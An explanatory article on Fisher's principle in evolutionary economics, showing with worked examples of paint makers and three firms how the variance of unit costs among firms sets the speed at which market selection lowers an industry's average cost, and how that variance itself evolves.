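# Fisher's principle in evolutionary economics: how variance among firms sets the speed of market selection

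## Selection among firms: basic terms and the origin of the principle

In evolutionary economics, Fisher's principle is that when better firms grow faster than worse ones, the industry average improves at a rate proportional to the variance among its firms. If all the firms are alike, differences in their growth cannot change the average. The economist J. Stanley Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, named the principle after a theorem about natural selection that the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Biologists also use the name for Fisher's unrelated argument about why most species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers.

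Evolutionary economists study an industry as a population of firms that differ from one another, while much of economics works with one typical firm and treats the differences as noise. The evolutionary approach is called population thinking, and Andersen's *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* describes it as a basic characteristic of the field. Metcalfe and Ramlogan's *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change* (2006) explains that firms can differ in almost any respect and still form one population, as long as the same selective forces act on all of them, for example because they sell to the same customers or hire from the same pool of workers. Metcalfe and Ramlogan add that an economy in which everyone behaved identically could not develop.

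### How an industry improves when no firm does

Suppose three firms make the same paint. Firm A spends 10 dollars on each can, firm B spends 8 and firm C spends 13. In the first year A makes 500,000 cans, B makes 300,000 and C makes 200,000. Together they spend 10 million dollars on a million cans, an average of 10 dollars per can.

Over the next year B's output grows by 7 percent and A's by 3 percent, while C's shrinks by 3 percent. The industry now makes 1.03 million cans for 10.24 million dollars, or about 9.94 dollars a can. Each firm's cost per can is unchanged, so the average fell by six cents only because the firms' shares of output changed. If all three firms had grown by 3 percent, the average would have stayed at 10 dollars.

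B should grow faster because, if all three firms sell at the same price, it earns the most on each can and has the most to spend on new capacity. It could also cut its price and draw customers away from the others. Neither step is automatic, since B's owners may prefer to keep the profit, and a later section covers industries in which the lowest-cost producer is not the one that expands.

In real industries, this kind of improvement occurs alongside others. Metcalfe and Ramlogan describe a common way to classify them. A "within" effect arises when a firm becomes more productive, for instance through an innovation. A "between" effect arises when output moves from less productive firms to more productive ones, as in the paint example. A third component, the net entry effect, comes from firms entering or leaving the industry. Fisher's principle concerns only the "between" effect.

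That effect can be large. Metcalfe and Ramlogan cite a 1996 study by Olley and Pakes, who followed individual plants in the American telecommunications industry after deregulation. They attributed the industry's improvement to capital moving towards more efficient plants, not to plants becoming more productive. Other researchers, studying other countries and periods or using a different accounting method, have found much smaller "between" effects.

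### Shares, fitness and the replicator equation

The algebra needs only a few quantities, and the paint makers supply a value for each.

| Firm | Output (thousand cans) | Market share (s) | Unit cost (h) | Fitness (g) | Change in share per year (ds/dt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.50 | $10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 0.30 | $8 | 0.07 | +0.012 |
| C | 200 | 0.20 | $13 | −0.03 | −0.012 |
| Industry | 1,000 | 1.00 | $10 (mean) | 0.03 (mean) | 0 |

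A firm's market share, written s, is its fraction of the industry's total output. Firm B makes 300,000 of the industry's million cans, so its share is 0.3. Unit cost, written h, is what a firm spends to make one unit of output. Firm B spends 8 dollars per can, so its unit cost is 8 dollars. A firm with a lower unit cost is more efficient.

Fitness, g, is a firm's growth rate of output, which for B is 0.07 a year. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, call the fastest-growing firm the fittest, whatever its costs, although in ordinary speech a "fit" firm would be a well-run or profitable one. If "fit" meant "efficient", efficient firms would be fit by definition, so defining fitness as growth makes it an empirical question whether low-cost firms are fitter, and the answer can be no.

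Some authors express fitness as a ratio instead. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, divide a firm's size at the end of a period by its size at the start, which gives 1.07 for B. They then divide this by the same ratio for the whole industry, here 1.03, to get the firm's relative fitness, which is about 1.04 for B. A firm with a relative fitness above one has gained market share.

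The share-weighted mean of any quantity is the sum of each firm's value times its market share. For unit cost that is

mean h = (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 13) = 10 dollars.

The weighted mean equals the industry's total spending divided by its total output. A plain average of the three costs would be 10.33 dollars, which does not match what the industry actually spends per unit. Andersen and Holm stress the need for weights in economics because the members of an economic population often differ greatly in size.

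The share-weighted variance measures how far the firms spread around that mean. Take each firm's distance from the mean, square it, multiply by the firm's share and add up:

Var(h) = 0.5 × (10 − 10)² + 0.3 × (8 − 10)² + 0.2 × (13 − 10)² = 3.

The variance is also weighted by market share, so a firm far from the mean adds very little to it until the firm has some size. A newcomer that makes paint for 4 dollars a can but has only a thousandth of the market would be twice as far from the mean as C, yet it would add less than 0.04 to the variance, while C adds 1.8.

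The last piece is the replicator equation, the rule that a firm's share grows at its own growth rate minus the industry average:

ds/dt = s(g − mean g).

For B this gives 0.3 × (0.07 − 0.03) = 0.012, so B's share rises at 1.2 percentage points a year. C's share falls at the same rate. A grows exactly as fast as the industry, so its share does not change. If A had grown by 2 percent, its share would have fallen even though its output rose.

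The equation follows from arithmetic alone. A firm's market share is its output divided by the industry's output, so the share's growth rate is the firm's growth rate minus the industry's. The industry's growth rate is the share-weighted mean of its firms' growth rates. The equation therefore holds for every industry, including one where the worst firms grow fastest. Economic theory is needed only to explain why firms' growth rates differ.

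The equation gives the rate of change at an instant. For the change over a whole period, Metcalfe and Ramlogan also divide by one plus the industry's growth rate. B's gain over the full year is therefore 0.012 / 1.03, or about 1.17 percentage points.

The paint industry illustrates the principle. Each dollar that a firm's cost is below the mean goes with two extra percentage points of growth. B gains share at 0.012 a year and C loses it at the same rate. Each can of paint that moves from C to B saves 5 dollars, so mean cost falls at 0.06 dollars a year, which is 0.02 times the variance of 3. If every firm's distance from the mean doubles, so that B's cost is 6 dollars and C's is 16, and the link between cost and growth stays the same, the variance rises to 12 and mean cost falls at 0.24 dollars a year. This is four times as fast because C loses share to B at double the old rate and each can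 that moves saves double the old amount. The next section gives the general derivation.

### From Fisher's theorem to Metcalfe's principle

Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. He wrote that the rate of increase in the fitness of any organism is "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time". Fitness here means reproductive success, and only the genetic part of its variance counts. George Price wrote in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972) that it had long been a mystery how Fisher derived the theorem and exactly what he meant by it, and biologists were still arguing about both at the time. Price also notes that Fisher reworded the theorem eleven pages later, for a species instead of an organism, and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

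Foster (2000), in *Competitive selection, self-organisation and Joseph A. Schumpeter*, traces Fisher's comparison with physics to Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical treatment of heat. On Foster's account, Fisher considered a population to be in equilibrium when its make-up had stopped changing because selection had used up the variety. Economists have more often used the term to mean a balance of opposing forces, as when supply meets demand. An industry's market can clear every day while the industry remains far from equilibrium in Fisher's sense, because its firms' shares keep shifting.

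Economists took half a century to connect Fisher's principle with economic evolution. Joseph Schumpeter, who made "creative destruction" the standard phrase for the way new firms and products displace old ones, called in the 1930s for "a quantitative theory of evolution". Andersen and Holm observe that Fisher had already provided one and that Schumpeter seems not to have known. They suggest this was because Schumpeter cared most about innovation, while Fisher worked on selection, and because many biologists had not absorbed Fisher's approach either. Foster's article suggests another reason, that Schumpeter saw little use in biological analogies for understanding economic change.

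Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter connected Fisher's theorem to selection among firms in a footnote in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the founding work of modern evolutionary economics. The book includes a formal analysis of pure selection, a process in which firms grow or shrink at different rates but none changes its methods. In the footnote, on page 243, Nelson and Winter wrote that this analysis "reminded us" of Fisher's theorem, and they quoted his sentence about the organism. The phrasing suggests that they did their own algebra first and noticed the likeness afterwards. Andersen and Holm think both results apply most obviously to pure selection, which leaves out the innovation that interested Schumpeter.

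Metcalfe turned the likeness into a principle in his 1994 article. Holm and colleagues, including Metcalfe, quote the definition from page 329: when selection acts on a population of diverse behaviours in a constant environment, the "rate of change of mean behaviour is a function of ..." across the population.

Metcalfe's version of the principle is broader and looser than Fisher's. It is broader because "behaviour" can mean unit cost or anything else that affects growth, whereas Fisher wrote only about fitness. It also leaves out genes, so it needs no theory of inheritance beyond the assumption that firms keep doing what they did before. It is looser because Metcalfe wrote "function of" where Fisher asserted an equality, so the exact relation has to be worked out for each model. Metcalfe also included a constant environment in the definition, which neither of Fisher's two sentences mentions.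 Holm and colleagues say that the principle's conditions are seldom fulfilled, because real firms' environments change and because selection can act on several conflicting characteristics at once.

Metcalfe's article also extended the idea from the mean to the other moments of a distribution. The first moment is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. Metcalfe states that the rate of change of each moment depends on higher moments. The variance determines how fast the mean changes, and higher moments determine how fast the variance changes, so the pace of selection changes over time. The article also covers increasing returns, where a firm's costs fall as it grows. Firms' costs then change along with their market shares, so the simple arithmetic of the paint makers needs an extra term.

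Four years later, Metcalfe (1998) devoted a chapter of *Evolutionary Economics and Creative Destruction* to the principle, under the title "Fisher's Principle and the Process of Competition". According to Foster, Metcalfe agreed with Nelson and Winter that Fisher's approach could give economists a formal basis, but held that the statistics apply to any evolving system, so economists who use them are not borrowing from biology. Foster names Josef Steindl and Jack Downie, who wrote in the 1950s, as Metcalfe's forerunners in economics. Metcalfe and Ramlogan also mention Downie as an early user of the idea that resources shift because firms grow at different rates.

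Foster admired the result but thought it incomplete, since a theory of how competition eliminates variety does not explain where new variety comes from. Andersen and Holm similarly liken variety in the form of variance to fuel that selection burns, so the process stops unless innovation supplies more. To account for both processes, evolutionary economists have turned to an equation that Price published in 1970. It splits any change in a population's mean into a selection effect and an effect of changes within the members themselves. Fisher's principle corresponds to the selection effect, which is why Metcalfe and Ramlogan speak of the "Fisher/Price theorem". Metcalfe (2010), in *Investment in the Theory of Evolutionary Competition*, still used the older name, "Fisher's Principle", for a model in which firms differ in their unit costs and in how readily they invest.

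## Why average unit cost falls at a rate set by its variance

The growth rates of the three paint makers all fit one rule. Suppose paint sells at 11.50 dollars a can. Firm A then earns a margin of 1.50 dollars on each can, B earns 3.50 dollars and C loses 1.50 dollars. Multiplying each margin by 0.02 gives the three growth rates of 3 percent, 7 percent and −3 percent. The simplest model of market selection assumes a rule of this form for the whole industry: every firm sells at the same price and grows in proportion to its margin, so that

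g = f(price − h).

The factor f is the selection intensity, which is how much higher a firm's growth rate is for each unit its cost is lower. Among the paint makers, f is 0.02 per year per dollar.

The value of f is the fraction of profit that firms reinvest, divided by the capital they need for each unit of annual output. Selection is therefore more intense where firms reinvest more of their profits and where capacity is cheaper. Suppose each firm reinvests half its profits in new capacity, and the capacity to make one more can a year costs 25 dollars. A firm with a margin of one dollar per can then spends 50 cents on expansion for each can it sells. That buys capacity for another 0.02 of a can, so its output grows by 2 percent a year.

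### The derivation

The price and f are the same for every firm, so taking the share-weighted mean of both sides of the rule gives

mean g = f(price − mean h).

Subtract this from the rule for a single firm:

g − mean g = f(mean h − h).

The price has cancelled. A higher price speeds up every firm by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them as they were. The replicator equation needs only those differences, and putting them into it gives

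ds/dt = s × f(mean h − h).

A firm gains share if its cost is below the mean and loses share if its cost is above it.

Mean cost is the sum of every firm's share times its cost. Each firm's cost is fixed, so the mean can change only through the shares:

d(mean h)/dt = sum of h × ds/dt.

Shares always add up to one, so the changes in share add up to zero. That makes it possible to subtract the same number from every firm's cost without altering the sum. Subtracting mean h, and writing out ds/dt, gives

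d(mean h)/dt = sum of (h − mean h) × s × f(mean h − h).

The two brackets are the same distance with opposite signs, so their product is minus the squared distance. The sum of each share times its squared distance is the variance, and therefore

d(mean h)/dt = −f × Var(h).

Because a variance is never negative, mean cost cannot rise as long as f is positive, and it stops falling only when every firm with any output has the same cost.

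### A worked example

Three firms have market shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and unit costs of 100, 90 and 80 dollars. Selection intensity is 0.01 a year per dollar, as it would be if firms reinvested half their profits and capacity cost 50 dollars per unit of annual output. Mean cost, weighted by market share, is 50 + 27 + 16 = 93 dollars.

| Unit cost (h) | Market share (s) | Distance from mean | s × distance² | Change in share per year (ds/dt) | h × ds/dt |
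|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | +7 | 24.5 | −0.035 | −3.50 |
| 90 | 0.3 | −3 | 2.7 | +0.009 | +0.81 |
| 80 | 0.2 | −13 | 33.8 | +0.026 | +2.08 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 61.0 | 0 | −0.61 |

The variance is 61, so the formula gives a fall in mean cost of 0.01 × 61 = 0.61 dollars a year. The last two columns give the same figure without using the variance. The 100-dollar firm loses 3.5 percentage points of share a year, of which 0.9 go to the 90-dollar firm and 2.6 to the 80-dollar firm. Multiplying each change in share by the firm's cost and adding the results gives −0.61 dollars a year.

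At a price of 100 dollars the three firms grow by 0, 10 and 20 percent a year, and the industry by 7 percent. At 110 dollars they grow by 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the industry by 17 percent. The share changes in the table are the same at both prices.

The figure of 0.61 is an instantaneous rate. If the firms' outputs rise by 0, 10 and 20 percent over a full year, mean cost falls by 0.61/1.07, or 0.57 dollars, to 92.43 dollars. Andersen and Holm include this division in the selection intensity by using relative fitness, which falls by 0.01/1.07, or about 0.0093, for each extra dollar of cost. Multiplying that by the variance of 61 gives 0.57.

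### Growth rates and profit rates

The same steps work for growth rates. If the price and the firms' costs are fixed, so are the firms' growth rates, and the industry's mean growth rate can change only because faster-growing firms gain share. Using g in place of h gives

d(mean g)/dt = sum of g × s(g − mean g) = Var(g).

This time the variance is not multiplied by f. Each firm's growth rate is f times as far from the mean growth rate as its cost is from mean cost. Variance is based on squared distances, so Var(g) = f² × Var(h).

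In the example this is 0.0001 × 61 = 0.0061. The industry's growth rate, which is 7 percent a year at a price of 100 dollars, therefore rises by 0.61 percentage points a year. The cost result gives the same number, because mean cost falls by 0.61 dollars a year and each dollar of reduction adds one percentage point of growth. This holds only if the price stays fixed and customers are willing to buy all the extra output at that price. A falling price would lower every firm's growth rate, which a later section covers.

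The mean profit margin, in dollars per unit, rises as fast as mean cost falls, at f × Var(h). A firm's profit rate is its yearly profit as a fraction of its capital. With 50 dollars of capital per unit of annual output and a price of 100 dollars, the three firms' profit rates are 0, 20 and 40 percent, with a mean of 14 percent and a variance of 61/2,500, or 0.0244. The mean profit rate rises by 0.61/50, or 0.0122, a year. This is half the variance because the firms reinvest half of their profits. If they reinvested everything, each firm would grow at its profit rate, and the mean profit rate would rise at a rate equal to the variance of profit rates.

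The algebra may be older than Metcalfe's 1994 article, since Nelson and Winter had already analyzed pure selection. Soete and Turner's *Technology Diffusion and the Rate of Technical Change* also appeared earlier, in 1984.

### Why "equals the variance" is true only of fitness

All of these results are cases of a more general one. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, notes that the mean of any attribute changes according to the covariance between that attribute and the growth rates. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. It equals the product of each firm's distances from the two means, weighted by market share and summed over all firms. If firms with red logos happened to grow faster than the rest, their share of output would rise, even if the colour had nothing to do with their success.

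The covariance of the growth rate with itself is its variance, so fitness is the only attribute whose mean always changes at a rate equal to its variance. The covariance of growth with unit cost h is −f × Var(h), so mean cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance of cost, with f as the constant of proportionality.

The units lead to the same conclusion.

| Quantity | Unit | Value in the example |
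|---|---|---|
| Mean h | dollars per unit of output | 93 |
| Var(h) | (dollars per unit of output)² | 61 |
| f | per year, for each dollar of unit cost | 0.01 |
| d(mean h)/dt | dollars per unit of output, per year | −0.61 |
| Mean g, at a price of 100 dollars | per year | 0.07 |
| Var(g) | per year, squared | 0.0061 |
| d(mean g)/dt | per year, per year | 0.0061 |

The variance of costs is in squared dollars and the fall in mean cost is in dollars per year, so the two cannot be equal. Multiplying the variance by f, which is in units of "per dollar, per year", gives the right units. Restating the example in cents makes the costs 100 times larger and the variance 10,000 times larger, at 610,000, but f becomes 0.0001, so mean cost still falls by 61 cents a year. Growth rates need no such conversion because their variance and the rate at which their mean changes are both in units of "per year,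 squared".

Even for fitness, the variance equals the whole rate of change in the mean only if each firm's own growth rate is constant. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, treats the more general case, in which the fitness of each type can depend on the numbers of all the others. Mean fitness then changes at a rate equal to the variance plus the average rate of change in the fitness of the types themselves. Baez points out that the variance alone has a less obvious meaning than the total.

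Baez interprets the variance of firms' growth rates as a measure of how fast their market shares change. Squaring each firm's change in share, dividing by its share and adding the results gives the variance, which in the example is 0.00245 + 0.00027 + 0.00338 = 0.0061. This sum is also the square of the speed at which the whole set of shares moves, with distance measured by the Fisher information metric. The two are equal even while the firms' growth rates are changing, and whether or not the average improves.

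Real firms rarely lie on a straight line that links cost to growth. Andersen and Holm write the selection effect as the variance times the slope of the best-fitting regression line through the firms, with each firm weighted by its market share. If f is that slope with its sign reversed, the formula for mean cost works for any set of firms whose unit costs stay constant. But the slope is then calculated from the same growth rates that move the mean, so the formula only describes what happened. It becomes a prediction only if something outside those growth rates, such as how firms invest, fixes f in advance. According to Andersen and Holm, George Price saw his equation mainly as a tool for deriving general relations and building theories, and less as a tool for numerical calculation.

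### Why the gap between the best firm and the average is a poor guide

An industry's average unit cost falls at a rate set by the variance of cost among its firms, so having a best firm far ahead of the average does not by itself make the industry improve quickly. The three industries below all have a mean cost of 93 dollars, a best firm at 80 dollars, and an f of 0.01.

| Make-up of the industry | Best firm's lead over the mean | Var(h) | Fall in mean cost per year |
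|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of output at $80, 99% at about $93.13 | $13 | 1.7 | $0.017 |
| The worked example | $13 | 61 | $0.61 |
| Half of output at $80, half at $106 | $13 | 169 | $1.69 |

Average unit cost falls about a hundred times as fast in the last industry as in the first, although the best firms' cost advantage over the average is the same in both. In the first, the best firm grows 13 percentage points faster than the average, but it has only 1 percent of the market, so very little output shifts to it. In the last, the best firms already supply half the market, and each unit of output that moves to them from the others saves 26 dollars.

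As the example of the paint makers showed, a firm's distance from the average unit cost enters the calculation twice, because it determines both how fast the firm's market share changes and how much each point of that change moves the average. Market share itself enters only once, as the base on which the firm grows.

A very efficient newcomer with a tiny share therefore adds little to the variance at first. Suppose one joins the worked example with a unit cost of 40 dollars and a thousandth of the market, while the other three firms keep their relative sizes. The gap between the lowest cost and the mean grows from 13 dollars to about 53, but the variance rises only from 61 to about 63.7, and mean cost falls by 64 cents a year instead of 61. The newcomer would need about 1.2 percent of the market to add as much to the variance as the 80-dollar firm does with 20 percent. If it keeps growing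 about 53 percentage points a year faster than the average, it will reach that share within about five years, so a small variance today does not imply a small variance later.

The worst firms also contribute to the variance, so looking only at the best firm leaves out part of it. In the worked example, the 100-dollar firm accounts for 24.5 of the 61 points of variance, about two-fifths, because it is large and its decline frees customers for the others. A firm with exactly average costs adds nothing to the variance, even if it is the largest in the industry.

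### What the result assumes

The derivation relied on four assumptions:

- Each firm's unit cost is fixed.
- All firms sell at one price.
- No firm enters or leaves the industry.
- The same f applies to every firm.

The most demanding of these assumptions is that each firm's unit cost stays fixed. If every firm in the worked example cut its cost by 1 percent a year, mean cost would fall by a further 93 cents a year, more than selection contributes. Such improvements belong to the "within" effect, which Metcalfe and Ramlogan calculate by averaging the changes inside firms, with more weight on the firms that grow. Biologists can more easily omit the corresponding term because, according to Andersen and Holm, changes within the members of a biological population are many times smaller than the selection effect, while in productivity data selection often accounts for a relatively small part of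 the total change.

When firms' costs change, it is also harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to selection. An analyst can weight firms by output and average the labour needed per unit, or weight them by employment and average the output per worker. Metcalfe and Ramlogan show that the two methods agree on the industry's total improvement but can divide it differently between selection and change within firms. If firms never change, both methods attribute the whole improvement to selection.

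Whether a cost counts as fixed also depends on whether the unit is the firm or the plant. Suppose the 90-dollar firm runs two plants of equal size, with costs of 85 and 95 dollars, and plants grow by the same rule as firms. The better plant expands faster, so the firm's average cost falls by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 dollars a year although neither plant has changed. Since the firm has a market share of 0.3, this adds 7.5 cents to the yearly fall in the industry's average cost. Someone with data on firms would attribute 61 cents of the fall to selection and 7.5 cents to improvement within a firm, while someone with data on plants would find a variance of 68.5 and attribute all 68.5 cents to selection. Metcalfe and Ramlogan point out that Price's equation applies at each level, to plants within firms as well as to firms within industries.

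The single price need not stay constant, since it cancels out of the result for costs, but it does have to be the same for everyone. If firms charge different prices and still grow in proportion to their margins, mean cost changes at a rate of

f × Cov(price, h) − f × Var(h).

The extra term matters when firms with higher costs make better products and charge more for them. In the extreme case, every firm sets its price the same amount above its unit cost. All margins are then equal, the two terms cancel, and selection doesn't change average unit cost, however much costs vary among firms. Buyers may be no worse off, because the more expensive products may be worth their price.

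In Metcalfe and Ramlogan's accounting, entry and exit add further terms to the change in average unit cost. If new firms with a unit cost of 85 dollars have 2 percent of output at the end of the year, when established firms average 92.43 dollars, they lower the industry average by 0.02 × 7.43, or about 15 cents. If firms with 3 percent of output and an average cost of 105 dollars close, leaving survivors that average 93 dollars, the industry average falls by 0.03 × 12, or 36 cents. The growth rule cannot represent such a closure, because under it a loss-making firm shrinks by a steady percentage and never reaches zero.

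A common f means that a dollar of margin produces the same amount of growth in every firm. If the owners of the 80-dollar firm reinvest half as much as the others, the firm grows by 10 percent a year at a price of 100 dollars, instead of 20 percent. Mean cost then falls by 35 cents a year instead of 61, and the price no longer cancels out of the calculation. Metcalfe built his 2010 model around differences of this kind, which a later section examines. Holm and colleagues think it is reasonable to teach with models in which firms differ only in cost, but warn against relying on them to explain real competition, in which firms also differ in the quality of their goods and compete for workers and capital.

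The selection intensity can also change over time. Andersen argues that Price's method suits short periods because selection pressures shift over longer ones, for two reasons. First, selection favours members that exploit opportunities quickly while a population is small relative to what its environment can support, but favours those closely adapted to the environment once it is crowded. Second, populations that interact, such as industries that compete or collaborate, change each other's conditions as they evolve. The value of f that fits an industry's growth rates in one year may therefore be wrong a decade later.

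## How the speed of selection changes as market shares shift

In the worked example, three firms with unit costs of 100, 90 and 80 dollars have market shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean cost of 93 dollars falls at 61 cents a year at first, but the variance that sets this rate changes as the shares shift. Predicting mean cost ten years from now therefore requires knowing how the variance changes.

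### How selection changes the variance

Selection changes the shares that weight the squared distances in the variance, and it also moves the mean from which those distances run. The movement of the mean drops out, because the distances, weighted by share, add up to zero. That leaves

dVar(h)/dt = sum of ds/dt × (h − mean h)².

Putting in ds/dt = s × f(mean h − h) gives

dVar(h)/dt = −f × m₃.

Here m₃ is the third central moment, the sum of each firm's share times the cube of its distance from the mean. A cube keeps the sign of the distance and exaggerates the large ones, so m₃ is negative when the firms furthest from the mean are mostly cheap producers. For the three firms,

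m₃ = 0.5 × 7³ + 0.3 × (−3)³ + 0.2 × (−13)³ = 171.5 − 8.1 − 439.4 = −276.

The variance therefore rises at first, by 0.01 × 276 = 2.76 a year. On balance, output is moving to firms further from the mean. The 80-dollar firm is 13 dollars from the mean and gaining share, while the 100-dollar firm is 7 dollars from it and losing share.

Each firm's growth rate stays constant if the price does, so compound growth gives the shares at any later date.

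| Year | Share of $100 firm | Share of $90 firm | Share of $80 firm | Mean cost | Var(h) | Fall in mean cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | $93.00 | 61.0 | $0.61 |
| 5 | 33% | 32% | 35% | $89.72 | 67.8 | $0.68 |
| 10 | 18% | 29% | 53% | $86.50 | 58.6 | $0.59 |
| 20 | 4% | 16% | 80% | $82.36 | 25.4 | $0.25 |
| 30 | 1% | 7% | 93% | $80.81 | 8.6 | $0.09 |

The variance peaks after a little over four and a half years, when the firms with the lowest and highest costs are the same size. After about nine years, the two firms have swapped their original market shares, the variance is back at 61, and mean cost is 87 dollars. From then on, mean cost falls more slowly, and late in the process the variance shrinks by roughly two-thirds every ten years.

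This qualifies the comparison of variance to fuel. Andersen and Holm write that "selection necessarily consumes variance", and illustrate this with a simulated population of 1,000 members of equal size, whose values for some characteristic are spread evenly across a range. Fitness rises linearly with the characteristic. Over four rounds of selection, the mean rises and the variance falls. Unlike this population, the three-firm industry has a small group far ahead of the rest, and under the same kind of rule its variance rises for more than four years before it starts to fall.

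Andersen and Holm also call selection "diversifying" if it raises the variance and "stabilizing" if it reduces it. By that definition, selection among the three firms is diversifying at first and stabilizing later, although the link between cost and growth never changes.

### Cumulants, and why the mean and variance are not enough

The third central moment also changes, at a rate that depends on the fourth cumulant. Cumulants are a series of numbers that together describe the shape of a distribution, and using them makes the algebra simplest. The first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment. The fourth is the fourth central moment minus three times the square of the variance. It is usually positive when a distribution has fatter tails than the normal distribution and negative when it has thinner ones.

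For growth rates, Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, write the whole series of rules in one line:

dKₐ/dt = Kₐ₊₁,

where Kₐ is the cumulant number a. With a = 1 this is the familiar result that mean growth rises at a rate equal to the variance of growth rates. With a = 2, it means that the variance rises at a rate equal to the third cumulant, and so on without end. Metcalfe's 1994 statement that each moment changes at a rate that depends on higher moments is a looser form of the same rule.

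Ahmed and colleagues use the growth of a mixed population to give cumulants a simple interpretation, which statisticians often think they lack. For firms, the starting point is the logarithm of the industry's total output, plotted over time. The slope of this curve is the industry's growth rate, which is the mean growth rate of its firms and so the first cumulant. The rate at which the slope increases is the second cumulant, the variance, and the rate at which the variance increases is the third. The cumulants are thus successive derivatives of a single curve. Ahmed and colleagues credit Hansen with noticing this connection in a largely ignored 1992 paper.

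At a price of 100 dollars, the first four cumulants of the three firms' growth rates are 0.07, 0.0061, 0.000276 and −0.000042. The variance of growth rates therefore initially rises by 0.000276 a year, and the third cumulant falls by 0.000042 a year. The third cumulant reaches zero, and the variance stops rising, after about four and a half years. The fall would take six and a half years at its initial pace, but it speeds up because the fourth cumulant becomes more negative.

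Karev (2023), in *On the scope of applicability of the models of Darwinian dynamics*, explains that the equation for the mean cannot predict the future on its own. It requires the variance at each point in time, the equation for the variance requires the third moment, and so on. Biologists call this problem "dynamic insufficiency", and some regard it as a serious defect of Fisher's theorem. Smerlak and Youssef (2015), in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics*, call the view that the theorem has no predictive power "overly pessimistic", since the full starting distribution determines every cumulant at every later date.

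Both points are correct, and which one applies depends on the data available. An industry's mean cost and variance alone are not enough to tell whether its improvement is about to speed up or slow down. Someone who also knows each firm's share and growth rate can calculate the whole path without using cumulants, as in the table of the three firms, but the result is accurate only to the extent that the growth rates persist.

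### Why only a normal distribution keeps its variance

In a normal distribution every cumulant after the second is zero, so nothing changes the variance. The shape of the curve shows why. Suppose an industry has a very large number of firms whose growth rates, weighted by share, follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The height of the curve at growth rate g is proportional to exp(−(g − m)²/2v). After t years, firms with growth rate g have multiplied their output by exp(gt). Multiplying the two and completing the square gives

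exp(gt) × exp(−(g − m)²/2v) = constant × exp(−(g − m − vt)²/2v).

After t years, the distribution is the same bell curve moved up by vt. The fast-growing firms that were in the upper tail are now in the middle, and the tail beyond them has the same shape as before. The mean therefore rises by v every year indefinitely.

Karev proves that only a normal distribution keeps a constant variance under selection. He corrects a textbook by Vincent and Brown, who had claimed that the variance of any symmetric distribution stays constant as long as it is small. Karev's counterexample is the double exponential distribution, which falls at a constant percentage rate on both sides of its peak. It is symmetric and can be as narrow as one likes, yet under selection its variance grows beyond any limit within a finite time. A symmetric distribution starts with a third cumulant of zero, but selection immediately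 changes the third cumulant unless the fourth is also zero. As Ahmed and colleagues illustrate, selection soon stretches a fat-tailed symmetric distribution upwards, which increases its variance. A thin-tailed one becomes lopsided in the other direction, and its variance shrinks.

No real industry can behave like the normal case for long. If the growth rates in the worked example followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, mean cost would fall by 61 cents every year and reach zero after about 150 years. The industry would run out of firms that grow fast enough much earlier. After a century the mean growth rate would be 68 percent, nearly eight standard deviations above its starting value. At the start, firms growing at least that fast would have supplied about three units in every quadrillion, and no industry is large enough to contain such a firm.

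Real growth rates and real costs have a best value, set by the best existing firm. Karev shows that the mean then moves towards that value and the variance goes to zero. Similarly, Sigmund (1984) notes in *A Survey of Replicator Equations* that if each type of self-copying molecule reproduces at a constant rate, all but one type vanish, unless some tie for the highest rate.

Smerlak and Youssef show that if growth rates form a continuous spread right up to the best one, the variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². After t years, a firm that grows more slowly than the best by 1/t a year has seen its output shrink relative to the best firm's by a factor of about 2.7. Most output therefore comes from firms whose growth rates are within roughly 1/t of the best. If the original spread was wide and even, the mean growth rate is about 5 percentage points below the best after 20 years and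 2.5 points below it after 40, by which time the variance is a quarter of what it was at year 20. With only a few firms, the variance disappears faster. Eventually only the two fastest-growing firms matter, and the variance then shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

Innovation can restore the variance that selection removes. In Smerlak and Youssef's equations, mutations add variance at a rate equal to their frequency times the average square of their effect. Squaring removes the sign, so harmful mutations add as much variance as useful ones of the same size. Suppose that in an industry of many firms, 5 percent of output each year switches to a new method that raises or lowers its unit cost by 10 dollars. This adds 0.05 × 10² = 5 a year to the variance of cost. Selection among the three firms of the worked example removes about 2.6 a year at year 20, so even a modest rate of experimentation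 could more than replace the loss.

In one of Smerlak and Youssef's simulations, 100,000 individuals start with a wide range of fitness and mutate occasionally. As selection uses up the original variation, the fitness distribution becomes strongly lopsided. New mutations then become the source of improvement, and by the hundredth generation the distribution is close to normal.

### Growth measured in whole periods

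The equations so far treat growth as continuous, but data on firms are usually annual. The natural measure is then the growth factor, R, which is a firm's output at the end of a period divided by its output at the start. If the three firms grow by 0, 10 and 20 percent over a year, their growth factors are 1.00, 1.10 and 1.20, with a mean of 1.07 and a variance of 0.0061.

A firm's new share is its old share times R/mean(R). If every firm keeps the same growth factor, next year's mean is therefore mean(R²)/mean(R). Since mean(R²) equals the square of mean(R) plus Var(R), the mean growth factor rises in each period by

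Var(R)/mean(R).

For the three firms, the increase is 0.0061/1.07 = 0.0057, so industry growth rises from 7 percent to 7.57 percent. The continuous formula gives 7.61 percent.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude from this formula that Fisher's theorem is incorrect if fitness means the factor by which a type multiplies in a generation, which they consider the most natural meaning. They accept the theorem if fitness means the continuous growth rate, the measure Fisher used.

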